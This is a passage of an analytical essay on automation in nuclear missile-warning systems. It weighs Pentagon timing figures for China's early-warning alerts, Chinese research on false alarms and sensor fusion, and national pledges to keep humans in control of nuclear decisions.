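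The article reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate, and expresses doubt that this is good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. For rare events, the figure could be even less reassuring than it looks. If a country launches a missile on one day in 100, and a system is right 78 percent of the time on both launch days and quiet days, then a launch will follow only about 3.5 percent of its launch predictions. This is because quiet days produce far more false predictions than launch days produce correct ones. A program that predicted "no launch" every day would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every launch. Nobody can tell whether 78 percent is impressive without knowing what Rhombus predicted and how often those things normally happen.

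### What contracts and budgets leave out

Companies overstate their use of AI because doing so helps them win contracts and investors, and they are unlikely to be contradicted when the people who know the details could lose their security clearances by speaking. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI sorting satellite data in seconds and helping operators recognise threats. The results it reports may be valuable, but none is a missile-warning system in service. They are a tool that predicted the failure of a satellite component, software that flagged aircraft repairs, and faster design of an interceptor.

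Requests can also be exaggerated, because the office that writes one must persuade others that its current tools are inadequate. Agencies also drop plans, so an analyst who counts a plan as a capability may be wrong. For example, the Space Force intended to build a mobile version of FORGE, called E-FORGE, but moved the money to higher priorities in its 2025 budget. Groller explained that change publicly. When officials give no explanation, a project that disappears from the open budget may have ended or moved into a classified budget.

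Classified budgets can hide a programme's purpose, contractor and cost. They affect the public record unevenly because the government needs to publicise early commercial prototypes to attract bidders, but needs to protect mature systems with known weaknesses. Open sources may therefore make American automation look more experimental than it is. They may also make it look more advanced than it is, because companies advertise successful demonstrations and seldom publish failures.

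Independent test reports could correct some of these errors, but they have become harder to find. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The Pentagon cited operational security. In mid-August the files were still on its website, accessible to anyone who knew their addresses.

Even a complete set of budgets would omit some of the most important changes in automation. For example, if a commander allows existing software to send alerts without an officer's approval, the change won't appear in any contract because the military hasn't bought anything.

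## The Pentagon's timing figures for China's warning system

When a commander lets software send alerts without approval, no contract records the change, but the alerts may go out sooner. Published warning times are therefore useful evidence, and the most specific recent ones describe China. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, published them in December 2025 in its annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). According to the report, Chinese infrared satellites "can reportedly detect an incoming ICBM [intercontinental ballistic missile] within 90 seconds of launch". In the same sentence, the department writes that an alert is "sent to a command center" and gives the time as "within three to four minutes".

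Korda (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that earlier editions of the Pentagon's report gave no such details. The figures appear in a passage on early warning counterstrike, the Chinese term for a posture the department describes as similar to launch on warning.

### One sentence, read closely

"Reportedly" is the most important qualifier. The department marks its own judgments in the same passage with "probably" and "likely", and elsewhere uses "reportedly" for things it seems to know from other people's accounts, such as the detention of a Chinese general. So the 90-second figure probably came from someone else, perhaps a Chinese publication, and the department repeated it without vouching for it. It is unclear whether "reportedly" also applies to the figure of three to four minutes.

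"Can" describes an ability, so the 90 seconds could be a design target, the best result in a trial or a typical time, and cloud or sunlight might slow detection. "Within" sets an upper limit, so detection after 50 seconds would also fit. The second limit is odd because it is a range, and a deadline is normally a single number. The range may mean that American analysts were unsure, or that some alerts take a minute longer than others.

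The Pentagon says the alert is "sent to" a command centre, which may not mean it has arrived, and does not identify the centre. It could be a technical post where specialists study satellite data, the headquarters of the Rocket Force (which runs China's land-based missiles), or a post that serves the national leadership. If it is a technical post, an automatic alert would not be unusual, because American satellite data also go straight to warning teams, where people begin to assess them.

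The word "incoming" is also premature. After 90 seconds, a Chinese satellite could have detected an American missile, but confirming that it was heading for China would take several more minutes of observation.

### Two ways to run the clock

The sentence specifies only that the first figure is measured from launch. The more natural reading is that the second is too, but it could be measured from detection. The table gives the times under both readings, assuming detection either at the 90-second limit or at 60 seconds after launch.

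| Detection after launch | Second clock starts at | Alert sent after launch | Time between detection and alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Launch | 180 to 240 seconds | 90 to 150 seconds |
| 60 seconds | Launch | 180 to 240 seconds | 120 to 180 seconds |
| 90 seconds | Detection | 270 to 330 seconds | 180 to 240 seconds |
| 60 seconds | Detection | 240 to 300 seconds | 180 to 240 seconds |

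Earlier detection lengthens the interval only if both times are measured from launch. Sixty seconds after launch is a reasonable guess at the earliest likely detection, because the lower atmosphere hides a missile from the older American satellites for about a minute. Chinese sensors that observe in similar infrared bands would have the same delay.

All these intervals are maximums. An alert sent 100 seconds after launch would also arrive "within three to four minutes", but would leave almost no time for a human check. The table therefore shows the longest such a check could last, but not whether one takes place.

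### What has to fit into the interval

A radio signal from geosynchronous orbit reaches the ground in about an eighth of a second, so the downlink takes almost none of the time. Processing takes longer. If Chinese sensors scan each spot every ten seconds, as the older American ones do, and the software needs three more scans to confirm that a hot point is moving, confirmation takes 30 seconds. Computing and relaying the message might add another 10.

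With detection at 90 seconds and both times measured from launch, people would have 50 to 110 seconds. If the second time is measured from detection, they would have 140 to 200 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds to read a screen and 60 to make a telephone call would always have time to approve or reject the alert, but would need at least 70 seconds to make the call too. The officer would have that long in about two thirds of the first range and all of the second.

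Software alone could also account for the interval, even though it looks long enough for an officer to review the alert carefully. Software that sends an alert only for missiles heading towards China needs minutes of observation before it can estimate their course. A large missile's engines stop after about three to four minutes, and the satellite can collect no more data on it after that.

The relay of warnings might be largely automatic too. Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019) describes an automated command network that lets top leaders skip levels in the chain of command. This is evidence that orders can travel down without each headquarters handling them, but it doesn't establish that warnings travel up the same way.

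### No official American time to compare

The United States has not published an equivalent figure for its own system. Hayes suspects that one is among the performance measures blacked out in the warning instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained. If he is right, the Pentagon has published the kind of figure about China that it redacts from its own documents.

In the United States, official interest in timing has centred on how long the president has to decide, a period that begins after the warning teams have done their work. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, responded to a request from Congress for a study of ways to lengthen that period.

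The nearest comparison is Blair's unofficial timetable, in which an American satellite detects a launch after about one minute and the warning teams must rate their confidence that an attack is under way by minute four. If both Chinese figures are measured from launch, they are very close to these times. The American teams make their judgment in the three minutes or so between, with help from software. On paper, at least, that is enough time for a hurried human assessment, so the Chinese figures don't prove that the process is too fast for people.

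### What the figures do to the odds

Bayes' rule can show how much the alert time helps distinguish three possibilities: software sends the alert alone, an officer checks it for about a minute, or several officers confer for at least five minutes. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 to 2. Both these odds and the likelihoods in the table are invented.

| How the alert is released | Starting probability | Chance of a three-to-four-minute figure | Probability afterwards | Afterwards, if the figure may be wrong |
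|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 17% | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| Quick check by an officer | 50% | 50% | 75% | 68% |
| Long conference | 33% | 5% | 5% | 13% |

Taken literally, the figures rule out a five-minute conference before the alert. The 5 percent allows for the chance that the clock started later than it appears to have. The evidence is ten times as likely with a quick check as with a long conference, so the odds favoring a quick check rise from 1.5:1 to 15:1.

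The likelihood ratio for software alone versus a quick check is only 0.8, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:3.75, and I would not defend even that small shift.

If the software has to wait for the missile's course, the two likelihoods could equally be reversed, which would give a ratio of 1.25. The one-minute spread might suggest that people are involved, since their response times vary more than a computer's, but an analyst's uncertainty would produce the same range. The figures therefore cannot distinguish level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the alert waits for approval, from level 6 or 7, where it does not.

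The last column accounts for the word "reportedly" by assuming a 30 percent chance that the figure is unrelated to the system's performance. If it is unrelated, the chance of a figure of three to four minutes is the same under all three arrangements, say 30 percent. The probability of the long conference is then 13 percent instead of 5 percent.

The Pentagon's timing figures don't cover what happens after the alert. Chinese officers could debate it at the command centre for ten minutes, and that would still be consistent with what the department wrote.

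### The satellites behind the 90 seconds

The Pentagon believes that China launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, with "likely infrared sensor payloads". They belong to the TJS series, which China describes as test satellites for communications technology. The Pentagon also calls the warning satellites Huoyan-1, or "fire eye".

Counts of these satellites differ. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, lists three (TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, cite a Pentagon estimate of five, and Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, gives a range of three to five. Some satellites in the TJS series may not belong in the count, because the Pentagon suspects that TJS-3, which has repeatedly approached other countries' satellites, does a different job. Cheng infers that the satellites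 have a partly military purpose because China has published so little about them, but that alone is weak evidence that they carry infrared sensors.

The satellites' positions matter more than their number. Gorgoń places them over the Indian Ocean, the South China Sea and the Pacific. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit sees about 40 percent of the Earth's surface, and Montana is on the far side of the planet from the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. A missile launched from an American silo would burn out before satellites over those two areas could detect it. Only a satellite over the Pacific could meet the 90-second figure for a launch from the United States, and China may have just one or two there.

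Gorgoń warns that losing a single satellite could blind the whole system. Dependence on one satellite also weakens any human check, because an officer would have no second view to help tell a reflection from a missile launch, much the same problem Petrov had in 1983.

In a newer report, published in late October 2026, the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency counted more than 510 Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites by the middle of that year, according to The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). That total covers many kinds of satellite and does not measure how fast a missile warning travels.

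### Radars arrive late

China has large warning radars at sites including Korla in the far west, Huanan in the north-east and Yiyuan near the east coast. Gorgoń cites a study by Logan and Saunders for a count of at least seven radars at six sites, and Chinese reports for a range of about 4,000 kilometres. The Pentagon writes that the radars "probably can corroborate" alerts from the satellites. Korda thinks this resembles American and Russian practice, but the Jamestown Foundation doubts that China requires a second kind of sensor to confirm an alert.

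If the missile comes from the United States, the three-to-four-minute alert would have to rest on infrared data alone, because radar cannot corroborate it in time. A missile that flies 11,000 kilometres in 30 minutes averages about 6 kilometres a second. It would come within the radars' 4,000-kilometre range roughly 11 minutes before impact, or about 19 minutes after launch.

The radar delay also affects how much China would gain by automating the alert. If Chinese missiles needed seven minutes to get clear, as RAND estimated for American ones in 1975, leaders would have to decide by minute 23. They would have 19 minutes if they acted on a satellite alert at minute 4, but only four if they waited for radar. This difference may explain why published estimates vary so much. Chinese leaders would have about 15 minutes at most according to a 2015 Carnegie Endowment paper, but a couple of minutes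 according to Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes.

Removing a 30-second human check from the alert would add less than 3 percent to the 19 minutes. It would add nothing to the four minutes, because the radars would still not detect the missile until minute 19. A state that waits for radar therefore has little reason to remove people from the first alert. The time saved would matter more against a missile from a nearby submarine, but the department's figures cover only intercontinental missiles.

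### A salvo and a hundred silos

The department adds that in December 2024 China launched several ICBMs "in quick succession" from a training centre into the west of the country. It takes this as a sign that China can fire many silo-based missiles rapidly, as an early warning counterstrike would require. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in Arms Control Today, notes that nobody had reported the launch before and that the Pentagon had described a similar one in September 2023.

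The salvo is good evidence about the final step, launch. It doesn't show that a warning triggered the launch, and a country that planned to fire its surviving missiles after absorbing an attack would also want to fire them quickly. The salvo provides no evidence about who or what releases an alert.

A November 2021 exercise comes closer to testing the use of a warning. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to fire from their current position. A person therefore made the decision, though the Chinese account does not specify whether the unit was nuclear.

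The department also estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles. Korda's team had not found enough evidence in satellite photographs to confirm this, though he acknowledges that the Pentagon may have other sources. The loaded missiles may lack warheads, since Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers. According to a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, storing warheads separately would delay retaliation by hours, possibly days.

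If the warheads are in storage, a four-minute alert is useful mainly for moving mobile launchers and protecting crews. A false alarm would then mean a wasted drill, so commanders could accept a more automatic alert than if it led straight to a launch decision. As China puts more warheads on missiles, the same software setting becomes more dangerous.

### Choices that the clock does not reveal

In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Logan and Saunders (2025) treat launch on warning as a set of design decisions. They conclude that China does not appear to have adopted the posture yet but has the three elements of a "rudimentary" version: sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command structure that can process warnings, decide and send orders quickly.

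Cheng is more inclined to think the shift is under way, but she too leaves open what form it would take. China would have to choose how much confirmation to require and whether to let anyone below the top leader order a launch. It could also keep the option of waiting until the first warheads explode. She expects Xi Jinping to reserve the launch decision for himself, because he has centralised power and his purges of the Rocket Force suggest he does not trust it.

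Distrust of officers has a less obvious effect on the alert. A leader who fears that subordinates will hide bad news may want warnings to reach him directly, but he may also worry that corrupt suppliers built the computers. Strict control over launch is therefore compatible with either a manual or an automatic alert.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that the evidence points to launch on warning. They think China could equally want early warning so that it can disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without necessarily firing before the enemy's warheads land. Better sensors might also serve a future missile defence. The timing figures are consistent with all these purposes, since each benefits from a prompt alert.

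### What China has put on record

China's government has not confirmed the figures or the posture. It came closest in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. Liang judges that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The white paper does not specify who performs these functions or under what conditions, and China had already promised better early warning in a 2015 defence white paper. China would probably have written much the same in 2025 whether its alerts were manual or automatic.

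A report that China submitted to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026 is a little more specific. Kristensen and colleagues quote it as describing a "highly centralized" command in which the Central Military Commission, the top military body, orders any increase in alert level. Under the policy it describes, China launches a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack". This phrase could mean that warheads have exploded or only that they are on their way.

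Chinese sources conflict on that point. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, would allow a counterattack before enemy warheads explode if China was certain that nuclear missiles were coming. The 2020 edition omits the passage. According to Gorgoń, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2019 that launch on warning violates the principle of no first use. The 2013 edition does not specify whether a person or a computer must determine that an attack is underway. China's 2024 statement with the United States on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes well after the alert.

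### Evidence from a rival

Most official disclosures come from the government that runs the system, whereas intelligence estimates come from outsiders who are trying to learn what that government is hiding and have secrets of their own to protect. Kristensen and colleagues explain that American statements about China's forces seldom include evidence, because it could expose sources, and that these statements can reflect institutional bias and worst-case thinking.

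Because the source of the 90-second figure is missing, readers cannot tell how it was obtained. If it came from a Chinese engineering paper, it may be a design goal. If American analysts calculated it from the sensor's likely performance, it contains no information about Chinese officers. Only a time observed during an exercise or a real launch would reflect what people did.

Past American estimates of China's warhead stockpile have been both too high and too low, so simply discounting the Pentagon's figures for exaggeration would not work either. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. That year, the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within a decade, but by its own later count the stockpile roughly tripled in four years.

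China's reaction is little help in judging the Pentagon's figures, because Beijing is about equally likely to stay silent whether they are right or wrong. Chinese officials often call the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but correcting a warning time would mean revealing the real one. If the published time is shorter than the real one, Beijing may also be glad to let a rival believe it.

Korda's repetition of the figures is not further evidence that they are correct. He notes that the Pentagon's report now includes mainly new information, so their absence from a later edition would be weak evidence that the Pentagon had withdrawn them.

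Chinese researchers make similar estimates about the United States. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* summarised a New York Times investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The match with the Pentagon's figure is a coincidence, since the Pentagon's 90 seconds is a reported time for Chinese satellites to detect a missile, while the Chinese researchers were forecasting how quickly Americans might decide to fire one.

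## Chinese military research papers on false alarms and data fusion

The Chinese government publishes almost nothing about how its missile warning system works, so foreign analysts look for clues in technical journals, where Chinese officers and engineers write about missile warning. Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom did this in April 2026 for China Brief, a Jamestown Foundation publication. They concluded that China probably has no firm rule requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack before a counterstrike, but that it is unlikely to automate retaliation.

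### The argument from the journals

Richter and Tom cite three engineering studies on false alarms. Two, with authors from the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, examine what triggers false alarms in infrared satellites. The third combines several scans of the small area where a moving object should appear next. All three aim to reduce equipment errors. Richter and Tom found no specific proposals for political or procedural safeguards, and infer that the military prefers technical fixes because extra procedures would slow a counterstrike.

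Other writings also suggest a preference for speed. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* calls for rapid response and high alert but hardly mentions false alarms. The director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

Richter and Tom cite military authors who want to fuse measurements from several sensors into one verdict. One fusion study, from two units linked to the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang, aimed to make missile detection faster and more automated.

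A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised their nuclear readiness. Xi Jinping endorsed human control over nuclear use the same year.

Richter and Tom count the absence of a confirmation rule from public texts as evidence that no such rule exists, but they are less strict with public statements against automation, which they accept as evidence of restraint. A government might keep a strict confirmation rule secret, and one with an automatic launcher would have good reason to publish reassuring statements. The newspaper article is still modest evidence of restraint, because the military had no obvious need to raise the subject in its own newspaper. But the article concerns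 the launch decision, and a country that would never let software fire a missile might still let it send an alert without approval.

### What a combined score can hide

Officers can check one sensor against another only if they know what each sensor reported. Fusion software may instead give them a single score. The table uses invented likelihood ratios comparing an attack with no attack. If the sensors' errors are independent, the software can multiply these ratios.

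| Situation | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors detect a missile | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The missile is still below the radar's horizon | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| The radar should see a missile but does not | 200,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

The score is the same whether the radar supports the infrared warning, adds nothing or contradicts it. If the ratios are right, the equal scores are correct, because the total evidence is equally strong each time. But the ratios may be wrong if designers overlooked a source of error, as happened with the Soviet satellites in 1983. Suppose reflected sunlight would produce the same infrared readings as a missile, so that the true infrared ratio is 1. The correct combined ratios are then 100, 1 and 0.05. A rule requiring both sensors to detect a missile would have accepted only the first warning, while the software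 gives all three the same score.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion is compatible with a two-sensor rule, since a system can keep the separate readings and show them beside the score. They worry that officers with only minutes to act will rely on a high-confidence verdict anyway.

Some Chinese researchers have worked on how to handle sensors that disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust*, criticise the Dempster–Shafer method, a standard way of combining uncertain evidence, for mixing conflicting evidence with the rest. In an invented example, one sensor gives a 99 percent chance that an object is a missile and 1 percent that it is an aircraft, while another gives 99 percent for a satellite and 1 percent for an aircraft. The basic method discards every combination in which the sensors disagree, so it concludes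 with complete certainty that the object is an aircraft. Lead author Li Changxi and his colleagues separate conflicting evidence from consistent evidence before combining them. Software that did this could also warn an officer about the conflict, though the method's stated purpose is more efficient fusion.

*Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System*, an older Chinese study, describes a less reassuring approach. Its model weights each recognition technique by its reliability and its agreement with the others, which suppresses isolated odd results. This protects against one faulty sensor, but it could also suppress a correct reading when only one sensor indicates that there is no missile.

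### Inside two of the cited papers

The false-alarm studies that Richter and Tom cite include a general survey, *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020). The review defines the false alarm rate as the number of false alarms divided by the system's running time. It traces false alarms to the surroundings and to the system itself. The Moon, sunlit spacecraft, ice clouds, fighter exhausts, forest fires, factories, snow, desert and calm sea can all look like missiles. Electronic noise and faults in hardware or software cause false alarms within the system.

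Most of the remedies the papers describe would work before anyone saw an alarm. Filters remove noise from the image, and other programs subtract the background. The computer then looks for moving points in one of two ways. It can apply a threshold to each image and join the surviving points into tracks, which is simple and widely used. Or it can follow every candidate through several images before deciding which tracks are real. The second method produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer missiles, but it needs so much computing that it is hard to run in real time.

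The last remedy involves an operator. When a signal crosses the alarm threshold, the system would automatically pass its features to a classifier trained on known false sources, using records of hot spots, reflective ground, weather and satellite orbits. If the classifier recognised a false alarm, it would notify the crew to help them judge the event. The system would also store the details to improve later results. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer recommends and a person decides. Lead author Li Wenjie and his colleagues do not explain whether the alarm would wait for the crew's judgment or go to a command centre in the meantime, so the alarm's release could be at level 5 or level 7.

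None of their remedies uses radar to confirm an infrared warning. This is consistent with Richter and Tom's conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because a survey of signal processing in the journal *Infrared Technology* would probably leave out radar confirmation whether or not Chinese officers had to wait for it.

The survey also describes no Chinese false alarms. Its historical cases are American and Soviet, including a December 1990 warning from a Defense Support Program satellite caused by a B-52 bomber in flight. Its sources for the alarms of 1979 and 1983 are an article in a Western defence journal and a CIA monograph. Li Wenjie and colleagues report that the American SBIRS satellites recorded over 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles. They offer this as evidence of a false-alarm problem, but an infrared event is not necessarily an alarm, and American crews have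 separate message types for explosions and fires.

In a follow-up study, Li Wenjie (2021) compared ground fires with rocket plumes in the infrared bands that warning satellites use, around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Most of the fires were brighter in the 4.19–4.48 micrometre band, and the plumes had a different pattern, so a satellite that measured both bands might tell them apart. This check would use only infrared data, without radar.

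Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017) take a different approach to fusion in *Temporal Spatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*. They feed several features from several sensors into a fuzzy neural network, which allows an object to belong partly to a category. The program combines the sensors' results at one moment, merges the combined result with the next moment's, and compares the outcome with a threshold. It repeats this until the result passes the threshold, then makes a decision. With a threshold of 95 percent, for instance, it might continue at 70 and 88 percent and stop at 96.

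The abstract does not mention an operator. The program stops when total confidence reaches a threshold, regardless of which sensor supplied the evidence. If such a program received both infrared and radar data, strong infrared evidence could reach the threshold before the radar had detected anything. This is the weakness Richter and Tom describe, though the program identifies objects rather than deciding whether to launch a missile.

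Li Changxi and colleagues cite work on judging whether an interceptor has hit its target, which suggests that the program is meant for missile defence. Li Wenjie's survey likewise describes infrared satellites as part of "anti-missile" warning. Elsewhere, Richter and Tom treat Chinese research on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as work for air and missile defence because the researchers describe it that way. The same reasoning would weaken the connection between the fusion papers and a nuclear counterstrike, but would not remove it. The same sensors can serve both purposes, and Li Wenjie and colleagues warn that a false alarm could even lead to a mistaken counterattack.

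### Three signs to look for

Richter and Tom admit that nobody can judge with high confidence whether China has a two-sensor rule, and they list three kinds of evidence that would suggest one:

- Fused data only advise or support people, instead of forming the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Leaders or political writers pay more attention to false alarms in strategic warning.

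They find few of these signs in current Chinese writing. However, they cite Li Wenjie's survey, which describes a classifier that would advise a crew, while the crew would make the judgment. The classifier would also assess infrared alarms on their own, so its result could be shown alongside a separate radar result. This only partly meets the first two conditions, because the survey does not describe a radar result or a fused one.

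There is some evidence of the third sign too. Richter and Tom, citing a June 2025 China Brief article, describe Chinese optimism that AI could help tell real alarms from false ones. But China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* also reports a significant debate about the vulnerabilities of using AI to process early-warning data. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. These are the views of researchers rather than leaders. Xi chaired a meeting on military AI in July 2026, but the press accounts do not mention false alarms.

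### The case for a two-sensor rule

Korda, by contrast, argues from the physical evidence that if China's radars can corroborate its satellites' alerts, as the Pentagon believes, then China seems to be developing a system much like the American and Russian ones.

A two-sensor rule requires both kinds of sensor, but having both does not prove that China has such a rule. China would want large radars even without one, because they predict impact points precisely and can support missile defence. Waiting for radar confirmation would also reduce China's time to respond, since its radars would detect a missile from the United States only about 19 minutes after launch.

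The fusion papers don't settle the matter either. The United States has combined satellite and radar data by computer since at least the late 1990s, while officially relying on two kinds of sensor. Anyone who applied Richter and Tom's method to American engineering papers alone might conclude that the United States had no two-sensor rule either.

An analyst who starts with even odds might weigh the evidence as follows. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the four items as independent.

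| Evidence | Chance with a firm two-sensor rule | Chance without one | Odds of a rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has both infrared satellites and large radars | 95% | 85% | 1.12 to 1 |
| Military authors publish work on fusion | 90% | 95% | 1.06 to 1 |
| Richter and Tom find no published proposal for a procedural safeguard | 85% | 100% | 0.90 to 1 |
| An official receives praise for removing security steps that slowed command | 20% | 30% | 0.60 to 1 |

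The analyst ends with a 38 percent chance that China has a firm rule, which slightly favours Richter and Tom. Most of the change comes from the praise for the official, even though those security steps may have had nothing to do with confirming a warning. Without that item, the chance would be 47 percent, close to the starting estimate. The satellites, radars and journal articles that the two sides emphasise hardly affect the result.

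### Reading hundreds of studies

Richter and Tom read a small number of papers closely. Lora Saalman had already made a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy from universities, military academies and defence companies for *Fear of False Negatives*, a 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She found that most of the research was methodical work on improving existing equipment, with a "relatively conservative" set of capabilities. According to Richter and Tom, she also found that the writers were mainly concerned with false negatives, or missed threats, whereas American military analysts were not.

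A military that mainly fears missing an attack would set its detection threshold low and accept more false alarms. But the 904 writings covered many kinds of equipment, and some came from institutes for armoured vehicles and optical fibres, so the finding may not apply to the people who run missile warning. It may also be out of date, since the two Early Warning Academy studies that Richter and Tom cite, from 2019 and 2020, are both about false alarms.

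*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, relies on technical papers alongside official, media and industry sources. Saalman argues that technical papers are crucial when governments do not explain their policies, and that they allow a more even comparison between countries. She also notes that Chinese academic analyses draw on Western writings and often discuss American systems. A Chinese paper about automated warning may therefore reflect Western writings more than the systems China's military is building.

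In November 2026, the New York Times published a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, for which the correspondent Chris Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that the researchers feared AI would help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two Chinese researchers estimated that AI could let the United States make a nuclear decision in 90 seconds, which became the most widely repeated figure.

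The ninety-second estimate cannot cover the whole response to an attack, because a satellite alone takes several minutes to determine roughly where a missile is heading. At most, it could describe how long leaders would take to respond once they had the information, or how quickly they might order an attack of their own.

Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the investigation reports fears and forecasts, does not show that AI can already find Chinese missiles, and includes no official statement from Beijing. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about China's own alerts. They suggest a motive for automating them, since officers who expect an American decision in 90 seconds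 may want faster warnings of their own.

### From a journal to a command post

A published method may never reach a warning centre. Li Wenjie was a doctoral student when he wrote the 2020 survey, and doctoral students write papers whether or not anyone plans to use their methods. China's National Natural Science Foundation supported both his survey and the 2017 fusion paper, which shows that it considered the research worthwhile. Neither paper provides evidence that the Rocket Force bought the software.

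Procurement records could help fill that gap. In *Tracking the DF Express*, a Federation of American Scientists guide to Chinese public data, Ji (2025) recommends combining images of weapons with text from the military's procurement website, company records, patents and academic articles. A fusion method that also appeared in a patent and then in a tender from a warning unit would be much more likely to be in use. Richter and Tom cite no such record, and Ji cautions that local procurement notices appear too sporadically for systematic collection.

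The papers that foreigners can read are also a selective sample. Ji writes that the Chinese government has limited foreign access to academic databases, and *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, examines the new restrictions. If censors remove papers about working systems and leave theoretical ones, Chinese automation will look more experimental than it is. But a missing document may have been removed for reasons other than secrecy. Ji describes how the army's official account on the social network Weibo deleted a patriotic article because it quoted a poem by a man whom the government considers a traitor.

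Searches and translations also add errors. The Chinese characters for "nuclear force" also occur inside a phrase that means "hardcore power", so a keyword search can collect texts unrelated to nuclear weapons. One translation program that Ji tested turned a classical phrase meaning "to what extent" into "geometry". Such mistakes are more likely to affect a review of hundreds of papers than a close reading of five or six. Readers can disagree about what a text shows even when the translation is perfect. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, considers reading Chinese publications for intentions less objective than examining satellite photographs of silos.

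The weakest part of Richter and Tom's evidence is the lack of Chinese policy papers on false alarms, because rules for warning crews seldom appear in engineering journals. Outsiders know about the American two-action rule because the military released its directives. A Chinese analyst who had read only American papers on infrared detection would not have learned of the rule.

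## Government pledges to keep humans in control

Governments rarely publish the rules that warning crews follow, but they readily promise that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had made some such promise by July 2026, as had India and Pakistan. Most are one sentence long, so how much they reveal about warning systems depends on a few words.

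### "Informing and executing"

In a joint paper submitted to the NPT review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions, whether the president was starting or ending nuclear use. The two texts share so much wording that they count as one commitment.

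"Informing" is the important word for early warning, because a missile warning informs the president. On a natural reading, the pledge therefore covers some of the steps before the decision. It can hardly cover all of them, because when the three governments made it, American satellites had been discarding most of their readings without human involvement for decades, at about level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Either officials did not consider that filtering "critical", or they meant something looser than human approval of each action. In both cases, the pledge leaves open who or what releases a strategic warning. An official could argue that software may send a report to a command centre by itself, because the critical action is the officers' assessment there.

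Chris McGuire, a former US official, described the origins of the American sentence in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. When he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Defense Department colleagues found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. He recalled that the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about. The Pentagon apparently did not expect to change anything to keep this promise, and could have made it whether warnings were manual or automatic. The story is some evidence that those officials had no plan to automate the launch decision.

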